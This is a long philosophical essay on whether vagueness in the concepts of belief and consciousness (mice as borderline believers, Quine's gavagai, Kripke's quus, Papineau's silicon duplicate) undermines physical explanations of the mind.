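If Block and Stalnaker are right, an explanation can succeed without entailing M even when M is determinately true. It would then be odd to fault an explanation for not entailing M when M is borderline. So their view does not support the claim that vagueness harms explanation. Chalmers has a useful test: an explanation has failed if M is determinately true and P does not entail it. Block and Stalnaker cannot use this test, so they need another way to tell when an explanation has failed.

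On Block and Stalnaker's view, research can also settle more of the cases that look borderline. If one kind of brain state turned out to underlie nearly everything we call belief in people, and mice had it too, Block and Stalnaker could say that the simplest theory identifies belief with this state, so mice have beliefs. This is close to Porot's view that belief is a natural kind. Chalmers and Jackson could say either that our concept of belief had always picked out the underlying kind, or that we had changed the concept slightly. On either account, vagueness would not have prevented anyone from explaining the mouse's mind.

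### Where does the borderline region begin?

The formal argument treats the lines between determinately true, determinately false and borderline cases as sharp. But it may be unclear whether a case is borderline, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

Suppose it is unclear whether anyone could properly use "belief" as strictly as Reflection requires, and therefore unclear whether Reflection is an admissible precisification. If it is admissible, the mouse is a borderline case of having beliefs, and if it is not, the mouse determinately has them. So it is unclear whether the mouse is a borderline case.

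The same thing happens with simpler devices. A thermostat that records how fast the room warmed yesterday, and uses this to set when it switches on today, seems to pass Storage. Some would conclude that Storage is too lenient to be admissible, just as "at least two grains" is too lenient a definition of "heap". Others might accept that the thermostat is a borderline believer. The precisifications may themselves be imprecise, since Flexibility doesn't say how many goals a creature needs.

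Chalmers says that a vague property has a large area where it is indeterminate whether the property applies, and that the boundaries of this area are also vague. His argument can allow for this if we apply it again one level up, to the sentence "M is determinately true". If this sentence is determinately true or determinately false, P entails the answer. If it is borderline, there is again no fact that P fails to entail. We can repeat this for any number of levels without reaching a definite fact that P leaves out.

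In practice, higher-order vagueness could still cause trouble by making bad explanations harder to challenge. Suppose a neuroscientist has no idea how a mouse remembers where food is. She might say she has nothing to explain, because it is indeterminate whether the mouse believes anything. If the borderline region has no clear edge, it could be hard to prove that the mouse falls outside it. But the mouse clearly returns to where it found food, and she can't explain how, whether or not we say it has beliefs.

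### Saying what needs to be explained

According to Chalmers, a reductive explanation has to say what needs to be explained, which he calls explication, and show how the lower-level facts bring it about. Explication is usually easy. For example, reproduction is roughly one organism producing another, so a biologist who shows how cells make this possible has explained it. But for belief, he says, explication "can be a major hurdle in itself". Joseph Levine, whom Ned Block quotes in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, describes explication as working a concept "into shape" for reduction.

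Chalmers holds that a rough analysis of a concept is enough, as long as we know what sort of properties the concept depends on. Whether something is a table, for example, depends on its shape and on what people use it for. There are awkward cases, such as a legless table that sticks out from a wall, but they don't make us doubt that shape and use are what matter.

Philosophers disagree about what belief is. Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to have certain dispositions, Fodor explains belief by inner representations, and Davidson argues that it requires language. If only one of them is right, the mouse may not be a borderline case. We may be calling it one only because philosophers have not yet settled what belief is.

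Chalmers can answer that whether belief is explainable in principle doesn't depend on which of these views is correct. On each view, belief depends on how a creature is organised, what it is disposed to do and how it is related to its surroundings. Leaving aside any conscious element, the lower-level facts fix all of this, so they fix who has beliefs whichever view is correct. This seems right, but it is little help to a neuroscientist who wants to explain belief now and has to choose what to explain. Two neuroscientists could successfully explain different things and still disagree about which of them had explained belief.

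In a later work, *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, Chalmers argues that conceptual analysis is possible but has limited philosophical importance, partly because of his view of how to handle verbal disputes. The two neuroscientists could avoid a verbal dispute by dropping the word "belief". One could say that she has explained how a mouse stores the location of food, and the other that he has explained how the mouse uses this location for different goals. If someone objects that neither is belief, the neuroscientists can ask what feature of the mouse is still unexplained.

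### If belief has a conscious element

A physical account of belief might leave out consciousness. Chalmers thinks physical facts don't entail facts about conscious experience. If he is right, and belief has a conscious element, a physical account will leave that element unexplained. John Searle argues that belief does have a conscious element, because what a belief is about depends on a conscious state, or on one that the belief can bring about.

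Chalmers doubts that any particular experience is essential to most beliefs. He believes that Don Bradman was the greatest cricketer of all time, and thinks he could have believed this even if thinking it had felt quite different. He finds it more plausible that a creature with no experiences at all would have only "pseudobeliefs". But he thinks pseudobeliefs could explain most of what we use beliefs to explain. For example, a hungry creature that pseudobelieved there was food on the left would still go left.

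We can add a fourth precisification to the constructed example, on which the creature must also be conscious. The adult human meets this too, so it is still determinately true that she has beliefs. But if Chalmers is right about consciousness, the physical facts no longer entail that she has them, because they entail that she meets Storage, Flexibility and Reflection but not that she is conscious. The explanation now falls short even for the clearest believer in the table, so vagueness can't be the reason.

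How much this matters for the mouse depends partly on whether consciousness has borderline cases too. If the mouse is definitely conscious, the new column has a "yes" that no mechanism in its brain explains, even though the mouse is still a borderline case of having beliefs.

Chalmers and Jackson point out that scientists already accept gaps of this kind. Scientists explained heat as the motion of molecules without explaining why heat feels the way it does, and most people still consider that an explanation of heat. A neuroscientist could likewise explain belief and leave any conscious element for later. Her explanation would be incomplete, but she would know exactly what it left out.

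## The case that vagueness undermines claims about explanation

Chalmers may be right that vagueness leaves no facts about belief unexplained, but vagueness could still undermine claims about explaining belief. A neuroscientist who says she has explained belief may have explained only a tidier notion of her own. A philosopher who says that nobody could explain belief in neural or computational terms may be asking for an explanation of a fact that doesn't exist. Other philosophers, by contrast, are sure that our own thoughts have definite contents, and conclude that physical accounts, which seem to leave those contents undetermined, must miss something.

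These arguments are easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the disputed claim is about borderline believers, such as the mouse, or clear ones, such as an adult who believes the food is on the left because she put it there.

### Stich's case against belief in science

On Stich's later account, when we say what someone believes, we compare their state of mind with one of ours, and which similarities matter depends on the conversation. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, he imagines two quiz-show producers who want a girl called Alice to win a little money but not the grand prize. One suggests asking her what E equals in Einstein's equation. The other objects that she knows that E = mc². The objection sounds right, although Alice can only repeat the formula. If the producers needed someone to solve a problem with the formula, they would deny that she believes it.

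Suppose a neuroscientist discovers how Alice's brain stores the formula and retrieves it when someone asks. In the producers' conversation, he has explained her belief that E = mc², but in a conversation about solving problems, she has no such belief to explain. If he stipulated that "belief" means stored information that a person can repeat, he would have something definite to explain, but it would be a more precise substitute for the everyday notion.

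In a critical notice of Stich's book, Marras summarises the objection that our way of sorting beliefs is unsuitable for science because it is hopelessly vague and depends on the context and the observer. Stich traces these doubts to Quine in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, reprinted in 2011. He accepts that everyday talk of belief has important uses, and his official thesis is that scientists should not use the notion, not that there are no beliefs.

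Stich also argues for this thesis without relying on vagueness. Imagine an exact physical copy of you on a distant planet just like ours. You believe that Eisenhower played golf. Your copy says the same words, but about a different statesman, so your belief could be true while your copy's is false. We would ordinarily say that the two of you believe different things. But Stich thinks that psychologists should explain behaviour by what is going on inside a person, and you and your copy are the same inside. He concludes that psychologists have no use for beliefs as we ordinarily sort them.

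Fodor conceded that scientists can't sort beliefs exactly as common sense does. He proposed that they use "narrow content", which you and your copy share, but Stich doubts that this would be any more useful to psychology. Hewson challenges Stich with experimental evidence that people's everyday concept of belief is itself narrow. If so, ordinary people would not insist that you and your copy believe different things.

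Sharpening a notion isn't obviously a failure, though. Physicists explained temperature as the average energy of moving molecules, and few would object that the everyday word "hot" is vaguer. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, argues that cognitive science's concept of belief was never simply the everyday one. Philosophers abstracted it from everyday usage, and scientists can go on refining it.

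Moore's example is a dog and a person who both go to the kitchen because they smell sausages frying. The person can infer far more than the dog can from the thought that there is food in the kitchen. But if we only want to explain why they went there, we could say that they have the same belief. A scientist can state which similarity matters for her purposes, and then whether the two share a belief no longer depends on the conversation. Moore also notes that psychologists disagree about whether infants understand other people's minds or merely follow rules about behaviour. He argues that the concept of belief is still useful in this debate, but he accepts that scientists may one day replace it with several narrower ones.

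Stich is right that anyone who claims to have explained belief should say what they mean by it. But Alice suits his argument because she is a borderline case. A physicist believes that E = mc² whether we judge by what she can recite or by what she can calculate. If neuroscientists explained how she remembers, understands and uses the equation, it would be hard to object that they had explained only a substitute for belief. Stich could reply that scientists want laws about everyone who believes that E = mc², a group with no fixed boundary. That is true, but useful generalisations often have vague edges. For example, tired people make more mistakes, although there is no exact point at which a person becomes tired.

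### Networks without separate beliefs

A different argument casts doubt even on whether the physicist has beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if a certain kind of computer model is the right account of human memory, then eliminativism is true. Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs, just as there are no witches. The paper doesn't claim that this kind of model is right.

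They think common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content and its own effects. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from either belief or from both, and we assume that there is usually a fact about which he used.

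To show how a memory could work differently, Ramsey and his colleagues trained a small neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. It had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They trained it on 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

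No part of this network stores the sentence "Dogs have fur". Each connection helps store many sentences, and the network uses many connections to produce each answer. So it makes no sense to ask whether it used one stored sentence rather than another. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences was identifiable as the added belief. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but they shared no feature, in the terms of network theory, that explained why.

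The three philosophers concede that the networks might store each sentence separately in some way nobody has noticed, and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument. They deny that a belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives a sentence, because that pattern lasts only a moment and you have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. They also deny that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce such a pattern, because one disposition can't be active while another stays idle, as Clouseau's beliefs can. Schwitzgebel would not accept this last objection, since he denies that a belief has to be a separate inner cause.

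The philosopher Andy Clark replied that a belief can be a cause without being a separate part of the network. Stich describes Clark's proposal in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991). Suppose you see a car crash and dial 999. Your belief that there has been a crash caused you to dial, but your belief that cats have fur did not, because you would still have dialled without the belief about cats but not without the belief about the crash. We can make these judgments without finding either belief in your brain.

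Stich answers with the example of Clouseau. Suppose only his belief about the train led him to conclude that the butler was lying. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then imply that the belief about the train was not a cause, although it was. The test fails when another belief would have led to the same conclusion, but it still works for the car crash, where there is no such belief. Clark can therefore explain many, but not all, ordinary claims about what beliefs cause.

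Dennett replies that everyday psychology is more a craft than a theory. Lecture notes from the University of Hong Kong, *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, compare it with everyday physics. When water runs towards the edge of a table, people jump back, unless the table has a raised lip. They predict what the water will do quickly and well, though a siphon may surprise them. A craft can keep working even if the theory behind it is false. In *Two Contrasts* (1991), Dennett says that everyday psychology is "here for the long haul".

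Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, accept that a reply of this kind could work, because on some readings everyday psychology contains no claims, and so no false ones. Bogdan (2015) similarly regards it as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about one another, with no commitment to how the mind is built. Frances Egan adds in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that a science can fail to support our everyday view without showing it to be false. Quantum physics doesn't support our ordinary ideas about tables and chairs, but that doesn't mean there are no tables or chairs.

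Clouseau's case does suggest that we sometimes think of beliefs as separate causes, which is more than a craft would require. But if the brain turned out to work like the small network, we could conclude that people had been wrong about how they store beliefs, rather than that they had none. Ramsey and his colleagues point out that astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about planets that did exist. But phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, never existed. They admit that whether belief is more like the planets or phlogiston is "a judgment call".

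A year later, Stich suspected that there might be no right judgment to make. If most of what we say about beliefs turned out to be false, "belief" might refer to something we had badly misunderstood, or it might refer to nothing. He thinks our intuitions about what words refer to don't settle which. If he is right, eliminativism would then be neither true nor false. This indeterminacy would affect even the clearest human beliefs, but only if common sense were badly wrong about them. Our doubts about whether mice have beliefs are no evidence that it is.

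### Quine on translation

People who say that no neural or computational account can explain belief usually point to some fact that such accounts leave open. One of Quine's arguments suggests that there may be no such fact.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part", a part of a rabbit that is still attached to the rest. Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached rabbit part, and you can't point to one without pointing to the other.

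She might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the answer is yes, the word seems to mean "rabbit", since an ear is not the same part as a foot. But to ask the question, she must already have translated the word for "same". If she translates that word as "belongs to the same animal as" instead, a yes also fits translating "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part". She can keep either translation of "gavagai" if she adjusts her translations of other words.

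Quine concludes that two manuals for translating a language could both fit everything its speakers say or would say, but disagree about what many of their words mean. He thinks there is no fact, even one we can't discover, that makes one manual right and the other wrong.

We use translations to say what a speaker of another language believes. So if Quine is right that translation is indeterminate, it may also be indeterminate whether the speaker believes that there is a rabbit in front of him or an undetached rabbit part. If a critic complained that neuroscientists can't explain why he believes one rather than the other, Quine could answer, much as Chalmers does about viruses, that there is nothing here to explain.

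This answer applies only where the two manuals disagree. Both agree that the speaker says "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past and not when a bird flies over, and a neuroscientist who couldn't explain that would have missed something, whichever manual she used. The answer also depends on whether other facts about the speaker favour one translation. Fodor suggested that the inferences a thinker tends to draw show that he is thinking about rabbits. Quine could reply that we can't say what someone is inferring until we have translated words such as "same" and "and", which raises the translation problem again.

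The mouse example can't replace Quine's argument here. A philosopher who says that science can't explain belief is normally thinking of people. She can accept that nothing settles what the mouse believes and still hold that science can't explain how an adult believes that the food is on the left. Quine thinks his argument applies to everyone, including speakers of our own language, so it does challenge her claim. Its breadth also makes it much harder to accept, since most of us are sure that we think about rabbits and not about their undetached parts.

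### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raises a similar problem about a person's own past thoughts in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). You have added only finitely many numbers in your life. Suppose they were all smaller than 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic asks how you know that you used to mean addition by "plus". Perhaps you meant another function, which Kripke calls quus. It gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5.

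| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All your past answers fit both functions. If you reply that you learned a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result, the skeptic can ask what you meant by "count", since you have also counted only finitely many heaps.

Kripke objects to the view that you meant plus because you would have answered 125 if someone had asked you for 68 + 57. Some numbers are so large that you would die before you could add them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. And if you always forget to carry when you add long numbers, your dispositions don't match addition, but you still mean addition and get it wrong, so what you would answer doesn't seem to determine what you ought to answer.

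The skeptic concludes that there is no fact about which function you meant. We can turn this conclusion into an argument against physical accounts of the mind:

1. People definitely mean plus, not quus.
2. The physical facts about them fit both equally well.
3. So the physical facts leave out something about what people mean.

Kripke's skeptic accepts the second premise and rejects the first. Someone who thinks that physical accounts are complete can agree with the skeptic or reject the second premise instead. Some philosophers reject it by appealing to David Lewis's idea that some properties and functions are more natural than others. If plus is more natural than quus, perhaps we should take people to mean plus when their behaviour fits both.

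The second premise is easier to defend if "the physical facts" include only what happens inside a person or machine. Fodor imagined two programs, one simulating a game of chess and the other the Six Day War, that by an unlikely accident make a computer go through exactly the same steps. The steps alone therefore can't determine whether the machine is representing pawns or soldiers. But someone wrote one program about chess and the other about a war, and those facts are also physical, or at least depend on physical facts. So Fodor's example shows only that a system's inner workings don't fix its contents. The physical facts as a whole might still fix them. Kripke's problem is harder because a person's surroundings and history also seem compatible with meaning either plus or quus.

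### Pautz on consciousness and definite thought

Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, thinks we may be able to accept that it is indeterminate whether we mean plus or quus. He does not think we can accept such indeterminacy in our thoughts about the qualities we experience, such as colours and smells.

Suppose Mary, a young child or perhaps an animal, notices the smell of some perfume and thinks, in effect, "this is here". At least two physical properties could be what she is thinking about: a chemical property of the molecules in the air and a property of her brain activity. Both help to cause her thought. Some philosophers identify the smell with the chemical property and others with the brain property. But Pautz thinks it would be absurd to say that nothing settles which of them she has in mind, because she is conscious of one quality and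 that is the one she is thinking about.

Pautz contrasts Mary with a simple system that has no experiences, such as a robot or perhaps an insect. It detects the same molecules, and this puts the same sentence, "this is here", into its inner store of beliefs. He thinks it is radically indeterminate what the system's sentence is about. But if a thought is about whatever stands in the right causal relations to it, he sees nothing in Mary's case that would make her thought more definite. He concludes that consciousness makes the difference, and that we can't reduce being conscious of a quality to a causal relation.

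The usual ways of ruling out strange interpretations don't seem to help. Mary has no theory of smells that fits one property better than the other. She may not be disposed to do anything that would favour either, and the two properties could be equally natural. To the suggestion that the smell is the chemical property and Mary is thinking about the smell, Pautz replies that this doesn't explain how she thinks about the chemical property rather than the other.

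Saying that smells and colours are outside the head is not enough to solve the problem either. When Mary looks at a tomato, its surface reflects certain proportions of photons, the particles that make up light. The tomato also has the more general property of reflecting those proportions of whatever particles play the role of photons. In a universe with a different kind of light, a tomato could have the general property without the specific one. Both are properties of the tomato, and both cause her experience. Pautz asks what could make her conscious of one rather than the other.

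Someone who accepts this indeterminacy can borrow the supervaluationist's account of the heap. On every way of making the vague language precise, Mary is thinking about exactly one quality, though which quality varies. So it is true that she is thinking about exactly one quality. If that is all she can know from her own experience, then her experience doesn't show that either of the two candidates is the right one.

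Pautz responds with the example of a brain in a vat that happens to be an exact duplicate of Mary's brain. If smells are brain properties, the duplicate experiences the same smell as Mary. If they are chemical properties outside the head, it may experience no smell. So if it is indeterminate whether smells are brain properties or chemical properties, it is also indeterminate whether the duplicate smells anything, which Pautz thinks makes no sense. His argument therefore depends on the claim that there must be a definite fact about whether something is having an experience.

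Even if Pautz is right, he has not shown that anything non-physical exists. He says his view is compatible with a form of materialism on which physical facts give rise to consciousness, although we can't analyse consciousness in physical terms. His argument would count against a neuroscientist's attempt to show that being conscious of a smell is nothing more than a causal relation, but not against an attempt only to find out which brain states go with which smells.

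If mice are conscious, a mouse that smells cheese may be thinking about that smell as definitely as Mary thinks about the perfume. It could still be indeterminate whether the mouse thinks of the cheese as food, and whether its state is close enough to ours to count as a belief. So a creature could be a borderline believer and still have some thoughts with definite contents.

### Could the mouse's indeterminacy spread to us?

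If the mouse is a borderline believer, that implies nothing about the adult who put the food on the left, including whether neuroscientists can explain her belief. Similarly, doubts about whether viruses are alive don't affect whether biologists can explain why a dog is alive.

Indeterminacy about content is more of a threat, because it might affect the adult too. There is some reason to think the ordinary kind doesn't affect her, or not to the same extent. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich says he can't tell wallabies from other animals that look vaguely like kangaroos. He can still believe that wallabies are marsupials, partly because other English speakers use the word "wallaby" for only one kind of animal. Fido has no community of speakers to settle whether he is chasing a squirrel or a furrel, and the mouse has none to settle whether it is thinking about food or about anything that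 tastes good.

But a shared language doesn't solve Kripke's problem. English speakers have done only finitely many sums, so those sums also fit some function that differs from addition only for numbers nobody has reached. It doesn't solve Quine's problem either, since his linguist was trying to translate the speech of a whole community. If these arguments succeed, it is indeterminate what even the clearest believers believe, and neuroscientists can't be expected to explain why an adult believes one thing rather than another if nothing makes that true. However, these arguments are about people who speak and add, and they would be just as strong if no creature were a borderline believer.

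## Whether consciousness is vague as belief is

Searle and Chalmers both suggest that only conscious creatures can have real beliefs. Many people think that consciousness is all or nothing. If both views are right, whether a mouse has beliefs depends partly on whether it is conscious, which is a question with a definite yes-or-no answer.

If there is nothing it is like to be a mouse, then on this view it has no beliefs, however cleverly it gets round the barrier. But a conscious mouse could still be a borderline believer, because it can't answer questions and may not recognise its own mistakes. So a sharp condition could show that the mouse has no beliefs, but not, by itself, that it has some.

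Chalmers accepts that there may be no fact about whether a virus is alive, but he thinks there must be one about whether a virus or a mouse has experiences. "These are not matters for stipulation," he writes (quoted in Chin's 2015 *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*). People who agree with him often compare consciousness to a light, which may be dim but is either on or off. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), the reviewer of a book by Michael Tye sees the appeal of this comparison, but also sees good reason to think that consciousness must have borderline cases if everything is physical.

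Even if consciousness is all or nothing, experiences can be vague in other ways. Someone who is half asleep has a confused experience, but definitely has one. You can imagine a speckled hen without imagining any particular number of speckles, and it can be unclear whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle. The dispute is about whether a creature or a state could be a borderline case of being conscious at all.

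### Papineau's silicon duplicate

Papineau (2003) argues in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* that scientists will never pinpoint the physical property that is consciousness, because our concept of consciousness is too vague to pick out just one. He is an a posteriori materialist, meaning he thinks conscious states are physical states, but that nobody could work this out just by thinking about the concepts.

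Scientists study pain in people by looking for a physical property that people have whenever they say they are in pain and lack whenever they say they aren't. Brain activity that occurs only in stabbing pains is too narrow to be that property, because people have other pains without it, and activity that occurs with both pain and heat is too broad. One surprising result is that people who take morphine for a pain may say that they still feel it but that it no longer bothers them.

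Papineau thinks this method will always leave several candidates. Suppose scientists find a physical property, P, that people have when, and only when, they report pain. P depends on the carbon-based chemistry of our brains. But anyone with P also has a structural property, S, defined by how the parts of the brain affect one another, whatever they are made of. In humans P and S always occur together, so no study of humans could show which of them is pain.

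A silicon duplicate of a human would have S but not P. If you pricked it with a pin, it would feel pain if pain is S, but not if pain is P. Asking it wouldn't settle the question, because it has the same organisation as a person and would say "I am in pain" either way. We can trust what other people say about their pains because they have both P and S, as we do. If surgeons replaced the pain mechanisms in someone's brain with silicon ones, that person's reports wouldn't settle the question either.

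Papineau thinks there is probably no fact about whether the duplicate is in pain. He compares the case to Ned Block's example of a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. When a petroleum product arrived that looked and worked just like whale oil, the word applied to it if the word meant anything with that appearance and use, but not if it meant a particular substance. Nobody had needed to choose between these meanings before, so there was probably no fact about whether it applied to the new product.

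He accepts that a question can have an answer we can't find. But he thinks this one has no answer, because our concept of pain refers to whatever it tracks in human beings, and in human beings it tracks P and S equally well.

Most people will still wonder whether the duplicate is *really* in pain. Papineau replies that we wonder this only because we think of pain as something over and above the physical properties. He thinks we make the same mistake that an Inuit speaker would if they knew all about the new product's chemistry, origin, appearance and use but still asked whether it was really whale oil.

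Papineau also thinks it is vague whether the duplicate is conscious at all. He writes that the duplicate "definitely feels as it does", but that it is vague whether this is enough like our own case to count as being conscious. This is hard to accept, because anything that definitely feels some way seems to be definitely conscious. Papineau presumably means only that the duplicate definitely is as it is, since he says that even stones have their own "mode of being".

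If Papineau is right, brain scientists could find every property that goes with pain in humans and still be unable to say which one is pain, because there would be no fact about which one it is.

A mouse can't tell us what it feels, so studying mice alone would not directly show whether they are conscious. Papineau makes this point about vervet monkeys. But a mouse's brain is much more like ours than the silicon duplicate's is. If mice have all the properties that go with consciousness in humans, this kind of vagueness gives us no reason to doubt that they are conscious.

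### Objections to Papineau

In *Thinking About Consciousness*, Papineau holds both that pain is a physical property and that the concept of pain is vague. Bermúdez, in *Vagueness, phenomenal concepts and mind-brain identity* (2004), argues that these claims conflict. If pain is a physical property, "pain" should refer to some physical property, but Papineau denies that it definitely refers to any.

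Mole's *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts* defends Papineau with an example about beer. Suppose a multinational buys Jones's Brewery and moves production elsewhere. It may be indeterminate whether the new beer is still Jones's beer, because nothing settled whether "Jones's beer" meant beer made in a certain way. But people who said "This is Jones's beer" before the takeover spoke the truth. Mole suggests that Papineau treat pain as supervaluationists treat the heap. It would then be true that pain is a physical property, but not true of any particular physical property that it is pain.

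This removes the contradiction, but it gives us no new reason to believe that "pain" is vague. Antony, in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006), finds several problems with Papineau's argument and concludes that it fails to show that "pain" is vague. Schwitzgebel, in *Borderline consciousness* (2023), also doubts that it is unsettled what kind of property "conscious" refers to. He thinks our experiences have an obvious property in common, and that the word refers to it. Papineau could answer that it is still unsettled which physical property the obvious one is.

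Chin thinks that Papineau is too pessimistic about what science can achieve. Biologists disagree about what counts as a species, and Chin argues that different groups can legitimately choose different meanings to suit their research. Scientists who study consciousness could do the same, as long as the evidence constrains their choice. Chin recognises that people might then rephrase the old question and ask, for example, whether what a creature has *feels* like what we have. Papineau would say that this question has no answer either.

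Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, apply a similar diagnosis to the dispute over whether consciousness exists. Illusionists say that it doesn't, because it would have to be non-physical and everything is physical. A posteriori materialists agree that everything is physical, but say that this includes consciousness.

Brown and Papineau compare physicists, who stopped believing in a supposed fluid called caloric when they found that no fluid flows from hot things to cold ones, with astronomers, who went on believing in stars when they found that stars don't sit in rotating spheres. Brown and Papineau think either group could have done the opposite, because nobody had needed to decide whether caloric was a fluid by definition, or whether stars sat in spheres by definition. They conclude that illusionists and materialists disagree only about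 how to make an unsettled word precise. Stich came to suspect much the same about the dispute over whether beliefs exist. But this diagnosis works only for people who already agree that everything is physical. Dualists, who think consciousness is not physical, disagree with both sides about what exists.

### Carruthers on consciousness in animals

Carruthers also thinks that there is no fact about whether animals are conscious. He accepts global workspace theory, on which a perception or feeling is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, such as those for speech, planning and reflection. Carruthers, in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, reasons roughly as follows:

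1. Our concept of consciousness comes from our own case, and in our own case a state is either conscious or not.
2. In humans, broadcasting is all or nothing too. Brain activity either reaches the threshold for spreading widely or fails to reach it.
3. Other animals have systems that are more or less like the ones that receive these broadcasts in us, and they resemble ours in some respects but not in others.
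4. It makes no sense to say that an animal's state is partly conscious.
5. Nothing in the way we use the concept in our own case fixes how similar an animal's mind must be to ours for the concept to apply.
6. So there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious.

A supervaluationist could accept both that consciousness is all or nothing and that there is no fact about whether a monkey has it, though this may seem odd. She can likewise accept that the mouse either has a belief or lacks it, although nothing settles which.

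Carruthers thinks it "doesn't matter in the slightest" that the question of whether a monkey is conscious has no answer. On his view, a mental state gains no extra property when it becomes conscious, so if we knew everything about how a monkey's mind works, and exactly how it resembles and differs from ours, we would know everything about it.

In a comment on the argument, Eric Thomson objects that experiences are real, so a theory that can't settle which creatures have them is incomplete. He thinks scientists who studied cats for long enough should at least be able to tell us that cats have experiences of some kind. Carruthers replies that this assumes experience is something over and above what scientists can describe from the outside. That is a fair reply to a dualist, but a materialist could also think that cats are conscious. She might hold that our concept of consciousness refers to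 a natural kind, and that cats have states of that kind whether or not we can tell this from how we use the concept.

Carruthers is nevertheless sure that even honey bees have beliefs. He thinks that having beliefs is a matter of how a creature's inner states combine to guide its actions, which scientists can study from the outside. A bee can therefore definitely believe that there is nectar to the north even if nothing settles whether it is conscious. But he can't also accept that belief requires consciousness, because then nothing would settle whether the bee has beliefs.

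### The case for a sharp boundary

Antony thinks that to understand a vague word, you must be able to conceive of a series of cases that runs gradually from things it doesn't apply to, through borderline cases, to things it does. For "bald", you can imagine men with less and less hair. But it is hard to find anything that could vary in this way for "conscious". Anything with a point of view is already conscious, so a point of view can't be what gradually builds up. The number of connections between brain cells could gradually increase, but we can't tell from our concept of consciousness whether consciousness depends on brain cells.

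Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, gives a related argument:

1. If something is a borderline case of a word, some description of it would show any sufficiently competent speaker what makes it borderline. For example, we can see why a man who is 5 feet 10 inches might be a borderline case of "tall".
2. No purely physical description could show this for "conscious".
3. No other description that philosophers have offered shows it either.
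4. So "conscious" has no borderline cases.

The second step depends on zombies, which are physical duplicates of people that have no experiences. Simon assumes that zombies are conceivable, and therefore that no physical description, however complete, rules out by itself that a creature is definitely a zombie. But a borderline case of consciousness would not definitely be a zombie. So if a physical description by itself could show that a creature was a borderline case, it would also rule out that the creature was definitely a zombie, which on Simon's assumption it cannot do.

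For the third step, Simon considers descriptions that mention experience, such as slowly falling asleep, or hearing a sound fade until you can't tell whether you still hear it. He thinks these cases fit just as well with a sharp boundary whose position we don't know. He also considers linking consciousness to states such as belief. If a creature were conscious exactly when it had a certain kind of belief, then a borderline case of having that belief would also be a borderline case of consciousness. Simon replies that we would then need a description that shows why the creature is a borderline believer, which would be just as hard to find. But if we can be borderline believers for ordinary reasons, as the mouse seems to be, it isn't obvious why this would be so hard. Simon would have to say that ordinary belief is not tied so closely to consciousness.

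Papineau and Simon both start from the fact that our concept of consciousness has few links to physical concepts. Papineau infers that nothing settles which physical property the concept refers to, whereas Simon infers that it has no borderline cases. These conclusions are less opposed than they look, because Simon thinks a word can be indeterminate without being vague, as "plus" would be if Kripke's skeptic were right. He leaves open whether "conscious" is indeterminate in that way.

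If consciousness has a sharp boundary, many explanations of it face a problem, because they identify it with processes that seem to have borderline cases. Broadcasting is an example, since a signal could reach almost enough systems to count as widely broadcast. Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of several familiar theories are false, including the theory that conscious states are identical to brain states. Simon says that no leading analysis of consciousness could then be more than approximately correct. Brain scientists could still discover which processes accompany consciousness in humans, but they could not say that consciousness is identical to one of these gradual processes.

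### Borderline cases that nobody can imagine

Schwitzgebel thinks consciousness does have borderline cases, and argues for this by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp line between what is conscious and what isn't, or there are cases in between. The first two options are very hard to believe. The third would mean, for example, that one species of toad could be just barely conscious while another, almost identical, was not conscious at all.

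Schwitzgebel finds no point, either between species or during human development, where many things change at once, as they do when water freezes. People going under anaesthetic also seem to pass through a variety of intermediate states. This makes it harder to defend a sharp line by comparing the beginning of consciousness to freezing. And if consciousness could appear suddenly while almost nothing else changed, it would seem to have little effect on what a creature does.

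Alternatively, consciousness might start very small, as a person with a single penny has very little money but does have some. Then some animal should have an almost empty experience, such as seeing one grey dot. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a dot. The same goes for ants and snails. We might have to count almost everything as conscious before we reached a creature with simple enough senses.

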